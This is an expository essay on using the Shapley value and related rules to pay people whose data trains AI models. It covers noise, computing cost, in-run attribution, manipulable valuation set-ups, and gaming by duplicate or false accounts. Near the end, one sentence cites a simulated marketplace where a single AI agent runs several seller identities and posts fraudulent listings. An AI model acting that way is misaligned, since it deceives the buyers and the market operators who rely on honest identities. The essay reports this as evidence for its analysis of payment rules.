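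∫ ∂f/∂x (t, t) dt, for t from 0 to 1

The derivative measures how fast worth rises as more of that group joins, and (t, t) means both groups are present in the same proportion. Here the worth is the sum of one curve for the rare language and another for the rest. The integral for the rare-language group equals the full height of its curve, $1 billion, whatever the curve's shape. Each rare-language contributor gets $1,000, and each of the other 99 million gets $9 billion/99 million, or about $91.

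If both groups were ten times as large and the revenue stayed the same, the payments would be $100 and $9. The gap would fall from $909 to $91, and with enough people it would fall below a cent, but the ratio would still be eleven to one. Differences vanish in Jia and colleagues' theorem in the sense that the gap between payments approaches zero.

A contributor's payment depends on their group's share of the revenue relative to its share of the people. If the rare language brought in only 1 per cent of the revenue, its contributors would get $100 each, like everyone else. In *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026) prove a similar result for training data that falls into clusters, where a model answers a cluster's test questions correctly if it has seen at least one example from that cluster. An example's Shapley value is then proportional to the number of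 test questions in its cluster divided by the number of training examples there. If the training data and the test questions have the same mix of clusters, every example has the same value, however different the clusters are.

Contributors can also receive $1,000 and $91 for a different reason. Suppose all text is interchangeable, but each of the million people supplies eleven times as much as each contributor outside the group. Together they hold a tenth of the data, so their Shapley values again total $1 billion. If they all left, the model would lose only about $105 million in value, because the remaining data would cover most of what they supplied. If the rare-language contributors all left, it would lose the full $1 billion. Groups with identical Shapley values can thus have very different bargaining positions.

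### The axioms at scale

Efficiency does most of the work when contributors are numerous and alike. Symmetry makes their payments equal, efficiency makes them total $10 billion, and $100 follows without any information about what anybody adds. What one person adds to the finished model explains only $10 of it. (Efficiency also takes the size of the pool for granted. If the developer is a player too, the contributors' total is smaller.)

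Multiplying all the leave-one-out values by ten would be a simpler way to satisfy efficiency, but Jia and colleagues prove that scaling of this kind generally violates additivity. Suppose the rare language is so short of text that 1 per cent more would raise its revenue by 0.3 per cent, against 0.1 per cent for everything else. The leave-one-out values are then $300 and $9, and scaling them to total $10 billion gives $2,500 and $76. If the developer kept separate accounts for the two products and scaled the values within each, the same people would get $1,000 and $91. It seems wrong for payments to depend on bookkeeping, and under the Shapley value they don't. Still, the $2,500 reflects the fact that the developer would gain unusually much from more text in the rare language, which the Shapley value leaves out here.

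The null player axiom separates contributors who add nothing from everyone else, and this boundary is very hard to locate in practice. Somebody who submitted random characters adds nothing to any coalition and should get nothing. An ordinary contributor adds $10 to the finished model and should get $100. The formula has no jump between the two, since a person who adds at most a cent to every coalition gets at most a cent. But a developer who looks only at the finished model cannot tell $10 from zero, because the random differences between training runs correspond to about $39 million in the running example, so somebody has to inspect the text itself. An equal dividend for everyone who submitted anything would break the axiom, because it would also pay people who added nothing.

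Contributors can also add nothing to the finished model without being null players. Suppose 1,000 people each supply the same indispensable fact, which the model needs only once and which is worth $1 million. Each person has a leave-one-out value of zero, because the other 999 still supply the fact. But whoever arrives first adds the full $1 million. Brajovic and colleagues show that each of k holders is first with probability 1/k, so each person here gets $1,000. This seems much better than zero, although it means people can earn money from copied data.

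Exact symmetry rarely applies to a real corpus, because hardly any two people contribute exactly the same to every coalition. An approximate version is more useful. The difference between two people's Shapley values is an average of the differences that swapping them would make, so people with nearly interchangeable data have nearly equal values. Failing to measure a difference between two people is weaker evidence that their values are nearly equal, because the test may be too noisy to detect one.

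Additivity makes pay depend on which uses of the model are counted. If the developer leaves the rare-language product out of the accounts, the people who supplied its text get nothing instead of $1,000, and everybody else still gets $91. The same problem arises when value is measured by test scores. Ghorbani and Zou defend additivity by pointing out that a model's score is usually a sum over test questions, so a contributor's value is the sum of their values for each question. Whoever writes the test therefore has considerable power over who gets paid. In Brajovic and colleagues' clusters, doubling the number of test questions about one subject, with the value of each question unchanged, doubles the payments to everyone who supplied data on that subject.

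### Equal dividends or an empty measurement

A data fund that had to pay 100 million people could cite these results in favour of equal dividends. The Shapley value, the best-known fair rule for dividing joint gains, gives people with similar data nearly the same amount. Calculating the remaining differences would take an enormous number of training runs, which equal division avoids. If the estimates are mostly noise, payments based on them would be largely random. When the mix of training data matches what customers want from the model, equal pay can be exactly right even for people who contributed quite different data.

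A critic could answer that the equal shares follow from assuming identical contributors. Any rule that satisfies symmetry and efficiency pays each of them $100, including a rule that ignores their data and divides the total by the number of contributors. The result would be the same for any curve, so it is not evidence about the data. Brajovic and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about deciding what to delete from a training set. They write that when all values are equal, deleting by value means deleting in an "essentially arbitrary order".

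The critic is right about the limit. Dollar differences shrink because more people share the same money, and a scheme that paid the rare-language contributors $100 instead of $1,000 would underpay them by 90% however many contributors there were. The argument from measurement is stronger, but it supports equal pay only among people whose data nobody can tell apart, not between groups whose contributions can be measured. A developer may be unable to tell whether one novelist added more than another, but can easily look up how much revenue comes from customers who use a particular language.

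Someone still has to decide who belongs in which group. The rare-language contributors receive $100 million in total if everyone is in a single group of 100 million, and $1 billion if they have a group of their own. They could then ask to be split again, by dialect or by subject. Each split could bring the payments closer to what people contributed, but the effects of smaller groups are harder to distinguish from noise.

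## Other weightings, noise and the cost of computing values

The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same weight, so a model trained on a hundredth of the data counts for as much as one trained on nearly all of it. A rule that gives up efficiency but keeps the other axioms can use different weights. Game theorists call any such rule a semivalue. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, restate the theorem that describes the whole family: every semivalue is a weighted average of marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. (They use a slightly stronger null player axiom, under which someone who adds the same amount to every coalition receives exactly that amount. Carla therefore gets $30 under every semivalue.)

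### Four rules and one curve

In the pool game with very many identical contributors, the sum that a semivalue pays out is easy to calculate. If w(t) is the weight on coalitions that contain a share t of the contributors, the payments total

$10 billion × ∫ F′(t) w(t) dt, for t from 0 to 1

The integral is the average slope of the curve at the coalition sizes the rule samples. With F(t) = t^0.1, four semivalues give very different totals.

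| Rule | Weight on coalition sizes | Payment to each contributor | Share of the $10 billion paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | All at t = 1 | $10 | 10% |
| Banzhaf value | All at t = 1/2 | $19 | 19% |
| Shapley value | Even | $100 | 100% |
| Beta Shapley (2, 1) | 2(1 − t), which favours small coalitions | $182 | 182% |

The Banzhaf value gives the same weight to every coalition rather than to every coalition size. This is like fixing q at 0.5 in Owen's formula, so nearly all the weight falls on coalitions that contain about half the contributors.

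The totals differ because the curve flattens. If the fund rescales the payments to fit its budget, every contributor gets $100 under all four semivalues, because the contributors are identical.

The choice of weighting matters when some data is scarcer. In the rare-language example, suppose again that 1 per cent more of the rare-language text would raise the revenue from that text by 0.3 per cent, against 0.1 per cent for all other data. After rescaling, each rare-language contributor receives $2,500 under leave-one-out, about $2,250 under the Banzhaf value, $1,000 under the Shapley value and $860 under Beta Shapley (2, 1). Putting more weight on large coalitions favours people whose data the developer would still like more of, while putting more on small ones favours people whose data is most useful for getting a model started.

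### Why researchers changed the weights

Researchers tested these alternatives mainly as ways to find bad training data, a task in which only the ranking of examples matters. Kwon and Zou argued that the Shapley value puts too much weight on large coalitions, where an example's contribution is hard to tell from chance. In simulations with 500 examples, an example's average contribution generally became smaller relative to its random variation as coalitions grew. Kwon and Zou then flipped the labels of a tenth of the examples in sets of 200. The mislabelled examples stood out in small coalitions, but in coalitions of more than 150, the confidence bands for correct and mislabelled examples overlapped on all four plotted datasets.

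Beta Shapley has two adjustable parameters. Raising the first puts more weight on small coalitions, raising the second brings the result closer to the leave-one-out value, and setting both to 1 gives the ordinary Shapley value.

The random variation in that analysis comes from which other examples are in the coalition. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) studied the randomness of training itself. It valued 20 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in five runs that differed only in the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value. In a larger comparison, fewer than 10 per cent of the images stayed in the top or bottom group across all runs, for any group size up to half the images.

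A semivalue multiplies each coalition's score by a weight, so errors in heavily weighted scores affect the result most. The Shapley value gives the single coalition containing all the other players as much weight as all the coalitions of half the players combined. The Banzhaf value weights every coalition equally, and Wang and Jia proved that this gives it the largest "safety margin" of any semivalue. The safety margin is the amount of noise in the scores that a rule can withstand before two examples with clearly different values could swap places in the ranking.

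This guarantee concerns order in the worst case, and it doesn't make any one person's contribution easier to detect. In the running example, one more contributor adds $19 to the value of a model trained on half the data, while the random differences between training runs are worth roughly $39 million.

### Paying money without efficiency

"Data Banzhaf" and "Beta Shapley" both treat efficiency, the requirement that the values sum to the total, as inessential, because a model's accuracy is not money and a ranking doesn't depend on the total. But a fund with $10 billion to distribute would have $8.1 billion left over under the Banzhaf value, and would be $8.2 billion short under Beta Shapley (2, 1).

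Kwon and Zou prove that two semivalues with the same total in every game must be the same rule, so the Shapley value is the only semivalue that always pays out exactly the full amount. If the fund rescales any other semivalue to correct the total, the result is no longer a semivalue because it loses additivity, as leave-one-out did in the bookkeeping example.

A contributor's rescaled payment can also change because of other people's data, even when the contributor's own data adds as much as before. Suppose 1 per cent more text in the common languages would now raise revenue by 0.05 per cent instead of 0.1. Each rare-language contributor still has a leave-one-out value of $300, but their rescaled payment rises from $2,500 to $4,000. Their payment under the Shapley value stays at $1,000. A fund that wanted to attract scarce data might welcome the increase, but it would then be setting prices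 for future data rather than dividing what people have already produced together.

### Counting the training runs

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the worth of every coalition. The 22 health centres in Ghorbani and Zou's experiment form about 4.2 million coalitions, which is just about manageable for a small model. For 100 million contributors, the number of coalitions has 30 million digits.

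In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia and colleagues compared several ways of estimating the values instead. The standard one, permutation sampling, draws random orders of arrival, records what each person adds and averages the results. It needs

(2r²N/ε²) × log(2N/δ)

orders, where r is the range of possible worths, ε is the permitted error (the square root of the sum of the squared individual errors) and δ is the accepted chance of a larger one. Every order then takes N models, one for each arrival. Suppose the fund in the running example wants a 95 per cent chance that the typical error is at most $10 per person. It would have to train about 4 × 10^27 models.

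Jia and colleagues' own method borrows from group testing, where a laboratory pools many blood samples and tests them together. It trains models on random coalitions and uses every score to compare all the people at once. If coalitions with Dan but not Eve tend to score higher than those with Eve but not Dan, Dan's value is higher. The number of models needed then grows like N(log N)² rather than N² log N. For the same guarantee, their formula gives about 10^23 models.

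These guarantees are pessimistic because they have to hold for any game. The Banzhaf value allows a more favourable calculation. Wang and Jia's estimator trains models on random halves of the contributors. To estimate a person's value, it subtracts the average score of the models trained without them from the average score of those trained with them, so every model helps to estimate everybody's value. Even so, if random variation between models is worth $39 million, reducing the standard error to $10 takes about 60 trillion models. At an unrealistically low price of $1 per model, this would cost 6,000 times as much as the fund has to distribute.

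### Scores from a single training run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for scoring training data without retraining the model. Training takes many small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of texts and computes a gradient for each one, which shows how changing the model's parameters would affect the loss on that text. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on the whole batch.

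In-Run Data Shapley, as they call their method, treats each step as a small game whose players are the texts in the batch. A subset's worth is the amount by which the loss on some chosen validation text would fall if only that subset took part in the step. Because a step is small, a simple approximation to this worth is accurate, and the Shapley value has an explicit formula. Text i receives

η (g_val · g_i) − (η²/2) g_i · H(g_1 + g_2 + … )

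where η is the step size, g_i is the gradient for text i, g_val is the gradient for the validation text, H describes the curvature of the validation loss, and the sum covers the whole batch.

The first term is positive if training on text i also improves the model on the validation text. The second corrects for overlap. Training on two similar texts moves the parameters in the same direction and usually reduces the validation loss by less than the sum of their separate effects. The difference is split equally between the two texts' scores, just as Ana and Ben split their $50 loss. By additivity, a text's final score is the sum of its scores over all the steps in which it was used, and the final scores of all the texts add up to approximately the total fall in the validation loss.

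A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so computing one for every text separately would be slow. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using the two much shorter lists of numbers from which each layer's gradient is built. Training produces these lists anyway, and multiplying them gives the same answer. Training ran almost as fast as usual with the first term alone and took about twice as long with both terms.

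They tried the method on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and the Pile, a large public text collection, leaving out its copyrighted material. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, about 16 per cent of the texts had negative scores. A model trained without those texts reached the same test loss in about 25 per cent fewer steps.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a text can contribute to outputs that don't copy it. They had GPT-4 write new texts on the same topic as a training passage but in different words. Among about 320,000 passages, the original ranked around 142nd on average in its contribution to these texts. A standard measure of shared vocabulary ranked it below 20,000th. They conclude that some contributors deserve a share of the income from outputs that don't resemble their work. The experiment is decent evidence that influence extends beyond copying,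 but a rank of 142nd doesn't show how large that share should be.

A payment scheme would also need validation texts chosen before training, because the method uses them at every training step. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) lists this as a key limitation. The developer doesn't learn which uses of the model earn money until after selling it. Wang and colleagues suggest saving copies of the model during training and using them later to approximate the scores.

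### Coalitions that never trained a model

In-Run Data Shapley computes an approximate Shapley value, but for a different game from the pool game, where each coalition trains its own model. Every step in the in-run game starts from parameters that everyone's texts from earlier steps helped to produce. A coalition's worth in this game is therefore a sum of small improvements to models that the coalition could not have trained by itself.

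The method also averages only over orders within a batch, while the batches come in a single order set by the shuffle. For texts in different batches, the result resembles one row of the table of arrival orders for Ana, Ben and Carla, rather than the average at the bottom.

This could have a large effect on payments. Suppose the model in the running example is worth $10 billion × F(t) after training on a share t of the data, and the developer pays people for the improvement during their own steps. Those in the first 1 per cent of the data would get about $6,300 each, and those in the last half about $13, although their data is identical. Everyone has the same chance of coming first, so the scheme is fair in the way that a lottery is. Real training curves have other shapes, but Wang and colleagues found that contributions do depend on timing. When they used a mathematical validation text,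 general web pages contributed positively in the first few steps, then negatively, and eventually almost nothing.

Wang and colleagues see the focus on one run as an advantage, because customers use one particular model, not an average of the models the developer might have trained. This is reasonable for explaining that model but less convincing as a basis for payment, since contributors have no influence over how the training data is shuffled.

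*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that methods that replay a training run hold the later data fixed, even though it can depend on the earlier data. A developer who notices halfway through that the model is weak at chemistry may buy chemistry texts, and might have bought different texts if some of the early data had been missing. Matlin and colleagues add that removing a document, reducing its weight slightly and changing the mixture of data are different interventions, and that an estimate for one doesn't justify conclusions about another. A developer deciding whether to pay a contributor usually wants to know what would happen if other data replaced that contributor's, which In-Run Data Shapley does not estimate.

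### How accurate the estimates are

The original method assumes that training uses plain gradient steps, but most developers use Adam or a close relative, which adjusts each parameter's step size according to its past gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derived a version for Adam that kept 95 per cent of normal training speed on GPT-2 small. In one test, the task was to find the source of a partly copied text among about 1,000 training passages. The Adam version ranked the true source third or fourth on average, and the original version ranked it 166th.

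Its scores also had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the measured effects of single Adam steps. This confirms that the approximation works for one step, but not that the scores predict how the finished model would have differed without the text.

Ding and colleagues also make the broader claim that the value of data depends on the optimiser. They estimated Shapley values by repeated retraining, once with each optimiser, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the estimates. The claim may well be true, but this figure is weak support for it, because retraining estimates can disagree just as much when the optimiser stays the same. In Wang and Jia's experiment, the rank correlation between runs with the same optimiser was 0.038.

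Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, used a more demanding test. They removed an example from one training step, repeated all the later steps exactly, measured the change in the final model's loss and checked how well two methods predicted it. Unlike In-Run Data Shapley, both methods track an example's effect through the rest of training. One assumes plain gradient steps, and the other, which the team developed, accounts for AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

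| Model and task | Rank correlation, AdamW method | Rank correlation, plain method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.73 to 0.84 | 0.37 to 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, learning to follow instructions | 0.28 to 0.67 | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| Small networks that recognise digits | 0.09 to 0.79 | 0.02 to 0.72 |

The ranges come from different learning rates, and the estimates were always worst at the highest rate. In the digit networks, Deng and colleagues also varied the step from which they removed an example. The estimates there were worse for examples that the model saw early, because errors build up over the remaining steps. This is discouraging for payments based on pre-training, where almost all the data is followed by many more steps.

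The computing power needed is falling quickly, and accuracy now looks like a bigger obstacle. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models* that storing the gradients of 10,000 texts for a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 140 terabytes. At that rate, one gradient for each of 100 million contributors would take 1.4 million terabytes. Their method stores compressed information from the output layer only, and they ran it on models of up to 32 billion parameters. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present software that runs several attribution methods on a 110-billion-parameter model with four graphics processors, although each benchmark run covered only 512 passages.

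### Choices that move the payments

Even a perfect calculation needs someone to define each coalition's worth. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) shows how much the results depend on that definition. In its example, an analyst fits a standard linear model with 100 variables to 1,000 records, but the method has no unique solution for a coalition of only 80 records. The analyst could defensibly use another method for small coalitions or assign them a value of zero.

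Diehl and Wilson varied the size below which a coalition counts as untrained, up to a tenth of the dataset. On a credit dataset, this could change the median person's Shapley payment by about five times the average payment, and some people's by fifteen times. The model trained on all the data stayed the same. Banzhaf rankings hardly changed, because very few coalitions are that small. But Banzhaf rankings were about as unstable as Shapley rankings when Diehl and Wilson changed how they scored the models.

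In the running example, too, if coalitions with less than a tenth of the contributors count as worthless, each rare-language contributor's Shapley value falls from $1,000 to $575, and everyone else's rises from $91 to $95. The values change because whoever brings the coalition up to the threshold gets credit for everything it is worth at that point, and each of the 100 million people is equally likely to be that person.

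Other seemingly technical choices have similar effects. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) reports that leave-one-out and two estimates of the Shapley value gave unstable values across 12 common ways of filling in missing entries. It recommends setting prices in advance, independently of any model. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) considers providers who supply a fresh sample of records for each evaluation. Their values vary from sample to sample, so a payment based on a single evaluation may be too high or too low by chance.

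Some of these choices make manipulation possible. Diehl and Wilson show that whoever runs the valuation can, with little extra work, search through many defensible set-ups for the one that pays a favoured group the most. According to *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026), adding noise to the validation data pushes Shapley values towards zero. A buyer who paid a fixed price per unit of Shapley value could therefore save money by using noisier validation data. Fixing the total budget in advance would remove that incentive, but it would still be possible to favour one group over another.

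### When a score improves on equal pay

Suppose the model in the running example costs $100 million to train and in-run scoring adds 5 per cent to that cost. The scores then cost $5 million, or five cents per contributor. This is trivial next to an average payment of $100, so whether the scores are worth using depends on how accurate they are.

Suppose the correct payments average $100 and have a standard deviation of $50. If the fund pays everyone $100, its typical error is $50. If it pays according to scores that have the same average and spread as the correct payments, and a correlation of r with them, its typical error is

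$50 × √(2(1 − r))

This is less than $50 only if r is greater than 0.5. At 0.28, the lowest figure for Llama in Deng and colleagues' test with the AdamW method, the typical error is $60, so the fund would do better to ignore the scores. At 0.84, the highest figure for GPT-2, it is $28. (This treats rank correlations as ordinary ones. Deng and colleagues also measured the effect of removing an example from a single step, not its Shapley value, so the correlation with correct payments could be quite different.)

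The fund could reduce the risk by moving only part of the way from equal pay towards the scores. If it multiplies each person's deviation from $100 by the correlation r, the typical error is $48 when r is 0.28 and $27 when r is 0.84, and it never exceeds $50. But the fund would have to know r, and measuring it for a large model would require the retraining that in-run methods are meant to avoid. The fund could measure r on small models and assume that it carries over, but this would be risky because Deng and colleagues' results vary so much between models and learning rates.

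## Duplicate data and split identities

Even if a data fund calculated Shapley values perfectly, contributors could exploit the payment rule, because anyone can open another account and submit the same data again. Symmetry gives equal pay for equal data. Ana, Ben and Carla know each other, so if a fourth collection matched Ana's line for line, they would ask who had sent it. A fund with 100 million contributors has only files and account names to go on, so it would pay two accounts with the same data equally, even if one person had opened both.

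### What a copy earns

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) gives the simplest case. Sellers A and B hold identical data, and either copy is enough to train the full model. In any order of arrival, the first seller adds all the value, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A submits the same data again under a second name, the model doesn't improve, but each of the three accounts now has a one-in-three chance of arriving first. A owns two of them and gets 2/3, leaving B with 1/3. With k extra copies, A gets (k + 1)/(k + 2), so nine extra copies give A 10/11 of the money.

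Contributors can also gain from copying when their data only partly overlaps. If Ana submits her translations twice, her Shapley value rises from $35 to $43.33, Ben's falls from $35 to $26.67, and Carla's stays at $30. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that copying raises the copier's total in any game with diminishing returns where copies add nothing to the model. Each further copy raises the total by less than the one before, and the total approaches what the copier's data would be worth alone. Ana's total would approach $60, and Ben's would approach his leave-one-out value of $10.

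In the running example, where 100 million people share $10 billion, the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters.

| Accounts with the same data | Total payment to their owner |
|---|---|
| 1 | $100 |
| 2 | $182 |
| 10 | $759 |
| 1,000 | about $47,700 |

When one person submits the same data from several accounts, the data is credited when the first of those accounts arrives. With more accounts, the first one tends to arrive earlier, when data adds the most value. Someone with ten accounts gains $659, which costs everyone else less than a thousandth of a cent each, so no individual has much reason to complain. But if everybody opened ten accounts, each person would get $100 again, and anyone who still had only one account would get about $20.

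A large provider can gain by splitting its data among many accounts, even without copying any of it. If a company with a tenth of the data joins as a single player, its Shapley value is about $303 million, because it often joins after much of the other data has been added. If it divides the data among ten million shell accounts, they receive $1 billion in total. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) removes this incentive by valuing a provider at the sum of its individual items' values, however it groups them, but this does not address copied items.

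### Repairs that leave money unpaid

Agarwal and colleagues prove that no rule can solve the problem for anonymous sellers and still pay out the full amount. Suppose a third seller, C, honestly holds the same data as A and B. Equal treatment then requires 1/3 each. A market that cannot tell C from A's second account must pay that account 1/3 too. Their own repair gives up efficiency. It multiplies each Shapley value by

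exp(−λ × total similarity to all other data)

where similarity runs from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for identical data, and λ sets the severity of the penalty. Han and colleagues propose different weightings instead. The Banzhaf value is one. Another is their "Robust Shapley value", which keeps the usual weights for large coalitions and cuts those for coalitions with fewer than half of the other players. Both give up only efficiency.

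The table shows the payments in the example with A and B, as shares of the model's worth.

| Rule | A, before and after copying | B, before and after | Total paid after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.50, 0.67 | 0.50, 0.33 | 100% |
| Banzhaf value | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.25 | 75% |
| Robust Shapley value | 0.50, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.17 | 50% |
| Similarity penalty, λ = 1 | 0.18, 0.09 | 0.18, 0.05 | 14% |

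Under all three repairs, A gains nothing by copying. But A still gets twice as much as B, so if the fund scales the payments up to spend its whole budget, A gets 2/3 of the budget again. Rescaling is less of a problem in a large pool because one copier among millions hardly changes the total. A first copy of data that nobody else holds would therefore still earn nothing extra under a rescaled Banzhaf value.

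B's losses are a problem in themselves. A competitor willing to lose money could copy B's data just to reduce B's pay. Honest contributors can also reduce each other's pay by accident. In the earlier example of 1,000 people who each supply the same million-dollar fact, each person gets $1,000 under the Shapley value but $1 million divided by 2^999, which is practically nothing, under the Banzhaf value.

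The similarity penalty is even harder to use at scale because it adds up each contributor's similarity to all the others. If the average similarity between two contributors is only one in a million, each person's total similarity to 100 million others is 100. Even at λ = 0.69, roughly the mildest setting that Agarwal and colleagues prove safe, this halves the payment a hundred times. A fund would have to penalise only near-copies. Agarwal and colleagues see some merit in penalising overlap, since it rewards sellers for unique information. This makes sense for a buyer who wants new data, but it seems unfair to 200 reporters who covered the same election.

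Han and colleagues tested the weightings on one set of forest records and two of images, with three to five honest players and one who added copies. The copier's share of the payments rose under the Shapley value in every setting, but not under the Banzhaf or Robust Shapley values. In theory, leave-one-out also gives no reward for copying, but randomness in training made its results erratic. These experiments are too small to show the drawbacks of the repairs in a large pool. In the running example, the Robust Shapley value would pay each contributor about $6.70 and leave 93 per cent of the money unspent.

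### Changing what counts as a contribution

Other researchers keep the Shapley formula but change the game it is applied to. Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, require every seller to also buy a model. Each account pays according to how much better the joint model is than the one it could train alone. A coalition's worth includes both these improvements and the quality of its model. A seller who opens a false account therefore collects another share of the revenue but must also pay for the same improvement again.

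In a test on handwritten digits, an honest party held images of 0 and 8, and a second party held images of 2 and 8 and made up to four copies of itself. When worth was defined as accuracy, the total Shapley value of the second party and its copies rose with every copy. Under the new definition, that total stayed equal to the honest party's value.

The proof assumes that data becomes more useful as other data accumulates, the opposite of the flattening curve in the running example, though Ohrimenko and colleagues note that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. A bigger obstacle is that most novelists don't want to buy a language model, and the scheme suits groups like hospitals that all want the same diagnostic model. In the running example, a plain registration fee would have to exceed $82 to make a second account unprofitable, and that would take most of an honest person's $100.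 The fund couldn't return the fees equally to all accounts, because the false accounts would get their money back too.

*Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) defines contribution causally. In its market, each seller supplies a column of measurements for a regression, a model that predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of columns. To value a coalition of sellers, the market has to fill in the other sellers' columns. The usual method estimates the missing values from the columns that are present, so a copy gets credit for the information in the original. Falconer and colleagues instead draw the missing values as if they were unrelated to the columns present. Only columns that the finished model uses then earn anything. If a copy is the original plus random noise, the regression gives it a weight of zero, so it earns nothing and the original's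 payment doesn't change.

This keeps all four axioms, including efficiency. But a coalition's worth is no longer what its members could produce with their own data, because every coalition is now evaluated using a model trained on everyone's data.

The test used simulated output from nine wind farms in South Carolina. One farm bought data to forecast its own production an hour ahead, and another submitted four extra copies of its measurements. The copier earned more than any other seller under the usual method, but copying did not change its revenue under the causal method. The similarity penalty also discouraged copying, but it left this farm with much less revenue than the other methods did, because neighbouring farms have similar wind.

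The proof doesn't cover exact copies, though those are easy to find by other means. An honest seller whose data is a noisier version of someone else's also gets nothing. When columns are strongly correlated, the method can test the model on combinations of values that never occur, and payments can be unreliable if there are few observations. It is unclear how to apply the method to a language model, because its contributors mostly supply more text rather than new columns.

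*Rethinking Data Value* (2025) gives up symmetry. Its method, Asymmetric Data Shapley, considers which data came first and which was derived from it. If Ana's collection is treated as the original and Ben's as a later addition, only the orders in which Ana precedes Ben count, so Ana gets $60 and Ben gets $10 instead of $35 each. In 100 synthetic markets, the method paid nothing for duplicates, didn't change the original providers' payments and still rewarded useful transformations of their data. But the fund needs a trustworthy record of who was first, and someone who independently produced the same data a day later gets nothing.

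### Fair shares and truthful prices

Once people know the payment rule, it also affects what data they supply. Ohrimenko and colleagues point out that a fixed price per data point encourages people to collect large amounts of poor or fake data. Rules that penalise overlap can instead encourage people to withhold data. Under leave-one-out, Ana and Ben earn $10 each, but if Ben keeps his data to himself, Ana earns $60. They would earn more by agreeing that Ben stays out and sharing the $60, even though the model would then be worth $10 less. The similarity penalty creates the same incentive. If their collections have a similarity of 0.8 and λ is 0.69, they earn about $40 between them when both take part, which is less than the $60 they could share if Ben stayed out. Under the Shapley value they earn $70 together, so they have no reason to withhold data, but the rule rewards copying.

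Suppose two sellers hold identical data worth $100 to a developer, and supplying it would cost one of them $20 and the other $30. Under the Shapley value, each seller receives $50, although the developer needs only one copy. To get the data cheaply, the developer should buy from the seller with the lower cost, but only the sellers know their costs.

*From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) studies what happens when sellers report their own costs. A platform uses the reports to decide how much of each seller's data to use, balancing the benefit to the buyer against the sellers' costs. In the paper's simulation, one buyer wanted to estimate an average and three sellers offered noisy estimates. One seller, whose true cost factor was 5, earned the most by reporting 9 if the platform paid by leave-one-out values, and by reporting 8 if it paid by Shapley values.

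Exaggeration benefits the seller because the platform then uses less of the seller's data, which lowers the seller's costs. The payment falls by less than the costs do, because it depends on how well the whole model performs, and the platform can partly make up for the loss by using more of other people's data. The resulting inefficiency was modest, about 8 per cent under the Shapley value, but the simulation covered only one small market.

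Fan and colleagues then apply two payment rules from auction theory under which every seller does best by reporting its costs honestly. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule pays each seller the difference that its presence makes to everyone else. In the example with costs of $20 and $30, the cheaper seller supplies the data and receives $30, the cost of the alternative. The Myerson rule pays each seller its reported cost plus a bonus that depends on how much of its data the platform would still have used if the seller had reported a higher cost. Fan and colleagues prove that this is the cheapest truthful rule that covers every seller's costs. The two rules are the same if nothing restricts how the platform combines the data.

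These results assume the platform knows what the data is worth to the buyer. If buyers can misreport this value too, no rule can be truthful, voluntary, free of deficits and efficient all at once. The second case is probably more realistic, because an AI developer usually knows far more than its suppliers about what their data is worth to it.

Truthful prices don't stop people from splitting their identities, either. Suppose the cheaper seller divides the data between two accounts, each reporting a cost of $10, and the developer needs both halves. VCG then pays each account $20, or $40 in total instead of $30. With ten accounts, the total is $120, more than the data is worth.

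A fund that divides money for data already in a model does not need to find out contributors' costs, because they have already borne them. It can use a fair division rule, as long as it fixes the list of contributors before anyone learns the rule. A fund that wants more data next year has to consider what its rule will encourage people to send.

### Rewritten copies and false accounts

Software can easily find exact copies, but the owner of a text can have a language model reword it any number of times. If rewriting cost $10 per million tokens, a new version of a 100,000-token novel would cost $1, and a second account would bring in $82 in the running example. Han and colleagues show that disguising k copies adds at most (k + 1)ε to the copier's income, where ε is the most that one version adds to a coalition that already has another. This is reassuring for rules that already resist copying,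 as long as ε is tiny, but the Shapley value does not resist copying. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) therefore treats near-duplicates and synthetic variants as attacks in their own right. It notes that paying by volume can be designed to withstand exact copying but does not deal with paraphrases.

Related markets already provide some evidence of this behaviour. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies a simulated marketplace in which a single AI agent runs several seller identities and posts fraudulent listings under them, each worded differently. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a study that examined three public registries for AI agents and flagged between 59.2 and 90.6 per cent of reviewers as part of coordinated campaigns by false identities. These figures are a reason for caution, but the rate in a data fund might be different because joining one may be harder than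 opening a registry account.

Penalties work only if detection is good enough. According to *FedMark-FM* (2026), splitting data among k accounts is unprofitable when

r × (k − 1) × δ ≥ the most that splitting can gain

where r is the share of duplicates that the fund detects and δ is the penalty for each. If the fund in the running example catches half of them, it needs a penalty of $164 to deter a second account. This is more than an honest contributor earns, so the fund would have to collect fines, and anyone it flagged by mistake would lose more than their whole payment.

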